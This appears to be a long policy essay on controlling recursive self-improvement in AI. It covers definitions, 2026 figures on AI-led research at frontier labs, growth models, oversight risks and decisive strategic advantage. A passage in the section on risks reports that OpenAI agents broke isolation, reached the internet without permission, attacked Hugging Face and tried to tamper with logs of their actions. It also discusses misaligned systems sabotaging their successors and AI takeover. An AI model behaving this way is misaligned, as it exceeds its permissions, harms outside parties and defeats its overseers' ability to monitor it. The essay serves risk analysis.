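# Controlling recursive self-improvement in AI: whether to win the race, influence the leader or coordinate

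## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would it mean to control it?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better, in repeated cycles. For about sixty years it was mostly a topic for philosophers and futurists. In 2026, frontier developers (the companies or state projects that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far) began publishing figures on how much of their own research their AI systems carry out. People use the term for several different things, and whether anyone should try to control recursive self-improvement depends a good deal on which one they mean.

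### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who published it in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition.

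Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply a chain of machines, each better than the one before, but they don't specify how much better. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, capability more than doubles within eight generations and keeps growing. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better successor, but capability always stays less than 22% above where it started.

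In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes it among many formulations. Whether anything like it holds for real AI research is an empirical question, and models of how fast the process could run depend largely on the answer.

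### Three ideas under one name

The meaning of the term has drifted since Good. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used "recursive self-improvement" to describe what a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself, would do. AI companies' models now write code, run experiments and help to train the next model, so what improves is a successor, or really a whole laboratory, rather than the program itself.

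*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by the AI developer Anthropic, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the post, called this the "maximalist" version that same month. He also described a "prosaic" version, in which AI labs become more productive and the gains compound.

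This vagueness causes trouble in practice. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer was in a working group that had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon realized they had to say more clearly what they meant by the term. Does it count if people still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, as Conitzer thinks is already happening? Does it count if the AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the next step?

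It helps to distinguish three ideas. First, AI can help people do AI research, as when a researcher decides what to try and a model writes the code. Second, AI can do AI research without people, from picking the question to training the next model. Third, there can be an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in which years of AI progress take months or less. Any of these can happen without the next, and progress can speed up greatly while people are still involved in the research.

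In 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed milestones, also in Cunningham's collection, that make this easier to see. At "adequacy", AI systems can barely keep a field going with no people in it. At "parity", taking away the AIs would slow the field more than taking away all the people. At "supremacy", taking away the people would speed it up. A laboratory at adequacy could run without people, but it would run worse, so its managers would have no reason to send the staff home, and there would have been no intelligence explosion.

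The opposite case, in which AI research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it, matters more for policy. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, argued in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 missed this possibility. A government that waits for full automation before it acts could therefore wait too long.

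Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion either. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes how a loop of AI improving AI could in principle produce hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, rather than staying constant as it does in exponential growth, and mathematically the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. In finite systems, frictions typically slow the growth into an S-curve long before then, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

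### How much of AI research AI does now

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure for August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development put the February share at under 1%. The post counted work that Claude leads under human supervision, and it noted that Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings. Because these models were judging work done by Claude models, the increase is easier to believe than the exact percentages.

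OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company, by its own measurements, now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, and AI agents across the research organization were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

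Those numbers measure activity rather than progress. Two other findings in OpenAI's post show more about how people and agents divide the work. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind them, because researchers will spend more of their time on the steps that AI does worst.

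Outside researchers reach a similar view. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. This finding does not cover systems that have not been disclosed. They also found that frontier labs do not systematically report how much of their work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI produced. The last figure would be the most useful, because it bears directly on whether AI systems could keep the cycle going by themselves.

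Conitzer tested a small part of this with an ordinary account by asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many kinds. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little computing power. The experiment is decent evidence that AI can carry out the routine steps of building a model, but weak evidence that it can build a model better than itself.

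The newest figures come from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29 and published their findings on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

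Taken at face value, these numbers imply that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and that AI multiplies this by about 1.7. That is compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, in which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

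METR's estimate is uncertain. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but readers have to take METR's judgment on trust. Even so, the estimate is much better evidence than staff impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

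METR's interviewees also said their research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. On this evidence, Anthropic in late 2026 fits the case METR had warned about, in which there is a real acceleration with people still in the loop.

### Two senses of "control"

Whoever controls the process of recursive self-improvement decides whether it runs, when it starts and how fast it goes. People control the resulting AI systems if they can correct or stop them, and the outcome in which they can't is usually called "loss of control". The choice between racing, influencing the leader and coordinating is about control of the process.

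A developer can have one kind of control without the other. It might have full authority over when to start and then find that the successor resists correction. Or its systems might obey perfectly while the developer goes faster than it thinks wise because a rival is close behind.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 illustrates how hard the process can be to control, even inside one company. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7 it put extra restrictions on one model, Astra, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. In the following week, by OpenAI's own account, the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers found other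 uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Work on Astra slowed, but the total computing power in the training OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

Controlling the process of recursive self-improvement matters partly because it is very uncertain whether people can control the systems it produces. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If methods for correcting these systems might fail, deciding when to build the next one is one of the few safeguards left.

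Conitzer compares a person who approves each step of self-improvement to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to simple systems in familiar cases, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman system's argument about an even more capable one. They would still approve every step, but they would no longer really be making the decisions. Sarma and colleagues also point out that research agents inside the labs already have insider-level access to code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems that come after it.

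Some people think that recursive self-improvement could itself make AI systems safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Conitzer thinks some help of this kind is a good idea but doubts that full automation can work. If AI takes over all research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what is good for people), creating that AI will be the last alignment work people do, and he does not think they understand the dangers well enough to do it well.

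Even if AI systems obeyed people, whoever controlled them could gain too much power. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still control the direction of the work and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In that scenario, Anthropic worries about authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation. Some people think the first developer to automate its research might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all other actors.

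### Three responses, and who chooses among them

An actor that wants a say over recursive self-improvement can compete to achieve it first and so be the one making the decisions. The startup Recursive is one of the purest examples. Conitzer describes it as "all in", and it advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website.

Instead of trying to win the race, an organization can try to influence whoever is ahead through information, advice or pressure. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic. METR isn't in the race, but it measured the pace of progress inside a leading developer and published a conclusion that outsiders can use. However, it had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic also decided what the public could read.

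A third option is to coordinate by seeking limits that rivals accept together. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing frontier development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

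One actor can do all of this at once. Within about six months Anthropic trained frontier models, let METR in and proposed the mechanism.

Different actors have different options. A state with frontier developers on its territory can support them, regulate them or negotiate with other states about them. The Trump administration has encouraged American companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. The companies decide from day to day how fast development moves. Their employees can't sign a treaty, but they can argue from inside the company or resign publicly. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a resignation post that Conitzer credits with bringing the question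 to a broader audience. Investors and philanthropists help decide which developers and outside evaluators can afford to operate. Smaller countries with no frontier developer have little prospect of winning a race, so their remaining options are to influence the countries and companies that might, or to help build an agreement.

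## How fast could it go, and should controlling it come first?

Governments, companies and donors can work on only so many AI problems at once. To show that controlling recursive self-improvement belongs near the top of the list, someone has to defend four premises:

- AI systems that do AI research could make AI progress accelerate sharply.
- Whether this goes well depends on how people run the process and on who runs it.
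- The chance to shape the process closes early.
- Work done now can make a real difference.

Most of the technical literature is about the acceleration, so that is the place to start.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study this question usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let L stand for the amount of research labor. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

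L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24% for the same amount of labor.

While the researchers are human, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, the researchers are copies of a program running on chips, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger.

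Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

| λ | β | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | about 17 months | about 26 days |
| equal to β | equal to λ | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | about 60 months | about 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Researchers have estimated that AI algorithms recently improved about threefold a year, and at that rate the same gain would take a little over six years. In the 60-month case, automation makes progress faster at first, but by the tenth doubling progress is slower than it is today. In the 17-month case, progress is still speeding up at the tenth doubling. The exponents in the two cases differ by only 0.2, and nobody has measured them well.

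Researchers often combine the exponents into one number, r, the "returns to research effort". In this model, r is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1. The most prominent recent paper is Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it.

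That is a big "if", and the calculation also starts from full automation, which no company has reached.

### Why the curve doesn't have to reach infinity

In the 17-month case, the doubling times shrink so fast that, on paper, infinitely many doublings fit into about 23 months. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the equation is also misleading about how growth would approach it, because it treats improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, since people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each step takes the "generation time".

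If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite too, however large the improvements are. For A to reach infinity by a fixed date, it has to grow without limit over infinitely many generations whose times add up to a finite total. If the nth generation takes 1/2ⁿ years, all of them fit into one year, but if it takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

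Whether a self-improvement loop reaches a singularity depends less on how much each generation adds than on how quickly the generation times shrink. Ord describes a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every pass but does not reach a singularity if the generation times shrink only as 1/n. A loop that adds only 1/n on the nth pass does reach one if the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

An older thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff shows the same thing with chips. Suppose AI researchers run on chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The result depends on each generation taking half as long as the last, and at some point a new chip can't be designed and manufactured that quickly.

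Ord expects AI research to run into a floor of this kind. Some loops take decades, such as inventing the next generation of chip-making machines, and others take months, such as developing better methods for the main phase of training. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out soon. He finds it quite plausible that growth will start at a human-paced exponential, speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster exponential and then level off.

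A floor on the doubling time may not matter much for policy, though. If the doubling time in the 17-month case could never fall below one month, the first ten doublings would take less than a week longer. Improvement would no longer be infinite, but it would still be a thousandfold in about a year and a half. Ord himself says a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-only progress into every year and bring many of the same dangers.

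His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to spot early. Measurements from a short period can't show whether growth will run away, because that depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it wouldn't lead to a singularity even if the pattern continued forever.

Ord also points out that A in these models measures efficiency rather than intelligence. The models describe a huge increase in the supply of AI labor. AI researchers could also make each system smarter, so the models may understate what would happen, but nobody has a good way to include intelligence in the equation.

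### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to quantify today's self-improvement loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Their test doesn't require full automation, so it can apply to a lab that still employs human researchers.

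The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. the return to research, which is the r of the earlier model
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

They use 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that scale.

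Together these figures imply a threshold of a 15% increase in research effort for each extra point on the index. Over 4.5 points this compounds to roughly a doubling, so the condition is that research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the current return per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers later reported in a survey that using Claude gave them a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the return is only a little over 4% a point.

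The threshold is uncertain, however, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple each year, that range alone puts r between about 0.4 and 2.1. At the top of the range, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which the 9% figure would exceed but a gain of 4% still would not. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself is probably right, but it depends as much on the engineers' fourfold estimate being an exaggeration as on the threshold.

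Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. An average over the past two years can therefore understate what the latest model adds.

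### What could hold it back

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run copies of themselves. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments and other development work. Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if a tenfold larger model needs tenfold larger experiments. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at scale, but AI companies already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and AI might find better ways to do it.

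Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past decade's algorithmic progress mainly benefits large models. If better algorithms only help when there is more computing power to use them, even a very large number of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually get stuck. But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because those were the ones they needed. Researchers short of chips might look for different ideas and find them.

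Uneven automation can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and progress then stalls until the other process improves. AI will probably be most useful where it can check its own results quickly, as in making code run faster, and less useful where a test takes months. Frontier training runs can take three months or more.

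Data could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are much better at optimizing code and proving theorems but only moderately better at everything else.

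Some of these limits could loosen over time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other, it expands chip production. There is also a financial loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. All of these are slower than a software loop because factories and data centers take years to build.

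In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support. His reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expresses a similar doubt with the phrase "lossy self-improvement", which suggests that the loop is real but loses some of its gain to friction on each pass.

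Thorstad is right that someone who predicts an explosion has to argue for it. But his point that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule one out, because β already accounts for it. With automated AI research, better technology would automatically multiply the number of researchers, which it didn't do in agriculture or drug development. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the extra labor outweighs the extra difficulty.

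Whether gains look modest depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. It isn't obvious which scale is right for AI in general.

Milder skeptics accept that AI research will be automated but doubt that progress will accelerate as a result. Some observers in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compare AI coding tools to digital spreadsheets replacing paper. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the case for pacing automated research that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made in a July 2026 letter. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found empirical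 support for rapid progress toward full automation, but treated how much acceleration would follow as a separate question.

In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. These forecasts are more than a year old, and AI has moved quickly since. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them divided over timelines and over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Yet 20 of the 25 put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, according to *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*.

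On this evidence, a sharp acceleration within a few years is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback has not yet crossed the threshold. They mainly disagree with the sceptics about where the trend leads.

### What would a take-off produce?

Growth models predict very little about what the resulting AI would do. Conitzer noticed this at the FAR.AI event, where his working group was listing conditions for going ahead. Some members wanted stronger cybersecurity first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, and one condition was that the AI not send out probes and take over most of the universe. He concluded that people were imagining different outcomes.

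The process might stall after producing somewhat better AI of the familiar kind. If it takes off, he sees three levels of result. At the lowest, AI is far better than today's at tasks such as hacking systems and proving theorems, but it mostly stays inside computers. At the next, it acts directly in the physical world, running factories and robots and perhaps building more of them, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest, it thinks about the world in ways that people can't grasp at all. Asking humans for feedback might then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, because the dog's preferences about dinner and the park don't help much with that decision.

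These levels call for different preparations. Hardening computer systems, including automated laboratories, makes sense for the lowest level but does little against an AI that builds its own factories. At the highest level, people couldn't give useful instructions even to a well-meaning AI, so they would have to decide beforehand what it should care about. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could argue that a take-off would stop at one level rather than another, and he isn't sure anyone has thought about it much.

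Anthropic's own post on self-improvement describes a fairly tame version of it. The post says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows, and that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of life for most people. Conitzer observes that this doesn't sound like the highest level, and perhaps not even the middle one. The post may well be right about drugs and elections, but an AI system can do serious damage through computer networks without waiting for either.

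### Does it matter how the process is run, and by whom?

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous. One is that dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. Defense might keep up in computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, though it might fall behind in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

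People could also lose oversight of the research, because as they do less of it, they have fewer chances to notice problems and less of the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then sabotage its successors. The attack on Hugging Face was a small early example of systems exceeding their assigned limits. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful AI before very powerful AI arrives.

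The remaining danger is to the balance of power. Courts, voters, boards and rival states can check one another only while none can vastly outthink and outmaneuver the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that an explosion could end that balance, and that even the prospect of a rival's decisive lead could tempt a state to strike first. As governments automate their work, anyone trying to seize power would also need fewer people to cooperate.

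Testing each AI system before it builds the next, keeping research agents isolated and limiting the speed of self-improvement could all change the outcome if the safety of advanced AI depends on how people run the process. How they run it would matter less if advanced AI were safe or dangerous whatever they did. If it were always safe, it would still matter who controlled it, and if it were always dangerous, people would have to decide whether to start the process at all. Few people who have studied the problem are confident that either extreme is true.

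Chan and colleagues don't claim that speed makes disaster inevitable. AI could become superhuman in a few narrow areas first, which would give society more time. New technologies may still need slow experiments and supply chains. AI could also speed up safety research, and if rivals quickly obtained similar systems, they could continue to keep one another in check. These are reasons to think the outcome is still open, and the argument for putting control first depends on that.

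### Does the chance to act close early?

New laws, agencies and physical defenses often take years to set up. In the fast case of the worked example, a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes 17 months. A government that begins drafting rules after the first doubling would probably finish after the tenth. This is why Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

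MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. For example, the United States and China could in principle each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty. Once one of them has clearly won, it has much less reason to make that promise.

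Waiting has some advantages. Early rules can aim at the wrong target, and people will understand the technology better in two years than they do now. If β turns out to be larger than λ, ordinary politics may have time to respond. AI research is also likely to speed up gradually as AI takes over more of it, so there could be warning signs. But as Ord points out about measurement, early signs may look much the same whether the process is about to run away or level off.

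The case for waiting is strongest for measures that have large downsides or are hard to reverse, such as stopping a whole line of research. It is weak for collecting information, because an unnecessary reporting rule wastes some staff time, while not having one could leave a government unable to tell which kind of growth it is facing.

### Can effort now make a difference?

Even an enormous and urgent problem is a poor use of effort if nothing helps. The most promising evidence that something could help here is that AI companies already have several of the numbers that determine how fast the process could go, though they haven't published them. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly share, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Ord would add generation times. No public figure exists for the share of spending that goes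 to running AI systems that do research. A cheap survey could also ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

There is some evidence that political action can slow AI development, which better measurement doesn't do. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects, and cancelled projects over three years totaled $85 billion. These campaigns weren't attempts to control self-improvement, and the cancelled data centers may be built elsewhere. Still, they suggest that politics can affect AI development.

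OpenAI's experience with Astra is less encouraging, since other projects absorbed most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra. A rule that slows one model may just shift the work to other projects. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favorite. This premise has the least evidence of the four. It is reasonably solid for measurement and preparation, but much more speculative for holding back a determined developer.

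### Is anything else more urgent?

Even if all four premises hold, another problem might deserve the money and attention more. Resilience to biological and cyber attack is the strongest alternative, because better vaccines, protective equipment and secure software would be useful whether self-improvement accelerates or stalls. They would also help against a person using an ordinary AI model. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion therefore have no reason to object to this work.

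Expecting an explosion makes some of this work more urgent, because physical defenses take a long time to build. AI may design a vaccine in a day, but a country without factories to produce it will still have to wait. Someone who expects a take-off in a few years should want to build the factories now. Resilience protects people against particular attacks, but it helps little if AI systems escape human control altogether or if the people in charge of them are the threat.

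Keeping automated research in one or two heavily guarded laboratories might make it easier to supervise, but it would also give whoever runs those laboratories extraordinary power. A government could succeed at controlling the process and make this concentration of power worse, so control isn't a good enough goal unless it's also clear who oversees those in control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on alignment. They object to the common view that humanity will either fail at alignment and lose control for good, or succeed and let AI solve the remaining problems. Their list of "grand challenges" includes AI takeover, takeover by humans who control superintelligence, destructive new weapons, the moral status of digital beings, claims to resources in space and damage to society's ability to work out what is true. They also list abundance, because people could waste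 its benefits.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. This argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. It holds even with no software feedback loop, no further growth in computing power and slower improvement in algorithms. If so, stopping self-improvement completely would still leave most of the challenges the paper lists. That is a serious objection to treating self-improvement as the only thing that matters, though slowing it would give people more time to deal with everything else.

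MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a test for which problems people can leave to later, more capable AI. A problem is a bad candidate if it arises before such AI exists, if the chance to deal with it closes before then, or if acting now would change when and how people use the AI's help. Engineered pandemics are a bad candidate because they could come early. Concentration of power is another, because a small group might entrench itself before anyone else had a useful AI adviser. Detailed rules for distant space resources look easier to postpone, unless an early grab for those resources proves hard to undo. The moral status of digital beings is somewhere in between, because customs and business models that form early can be hard to change.

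Controlling self-improvement can't wait for superintelligent advice either, because self-improvement is how the superintelligence would be produced. It therefore belongs with pandemics and concentration of power among the problems to work on early. How to divide effort among them depends mostly on the odds of a sharp acceleration. Someone who thinks it very unlikely should put resilience first and fund better measurement in case they are wrong. Someone who puts the chance at one in five or higher has good reason to make controlling self-improvement the top priority, while still starting now on physical defenses that are slow to build.

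## Would the first developer to automate AI research gain a decisive lead?

People who want to win the race to automate AI research and people who dread losing it tend to believe that a small early lead would become a very large one. Ord counts this among the dangers of self-improvement, which would widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind and make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

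### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage great enough for "complete world domination". The idea is now influential outside philosophy. A 2026 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how learning the term made Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand.

Bostrom's argument compares the leading project's head start over the next with the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes a few weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes twenty years, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. For anything in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. A project that had superintelligence to itself for some months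 might use the time to stop its rivals, and could then set up a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

A fast take-off isn't enough for this. The leader also has to stop others from copying its work, and it has to be able to turn better AI into power over people who don't want to obey it. (It must also choose to do so, and what a winner would do with its lead is a separate problem.)

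### Turning months into capability

Suppose that AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months and that the leader is four months ahead, so its system is twice as capable as the follower's. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times faster. Over the next four months, its capability doubles ten times. The follower, still working at the old pace, takes those four months to reach the point where the leader automated. By then the leader is ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

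The follower then automates too and goes through the same ten doublings over the next four months. It is always where the leader was four months earlier, so by that measure the lead is constant. If the lead is instead the time the follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's current level, it climbs from 4 months to 40 and drops back to 4 when the follower automates. The factor of 1,000 remains for as long as both keep up the faster pace.

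With a lead of L months, a doubling time of d months and a speed-up of s, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(sL/d) when the follower reaches the same point. For a doubling time of four months, this gives:

| Speed-up from automation | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 8 | 64 |
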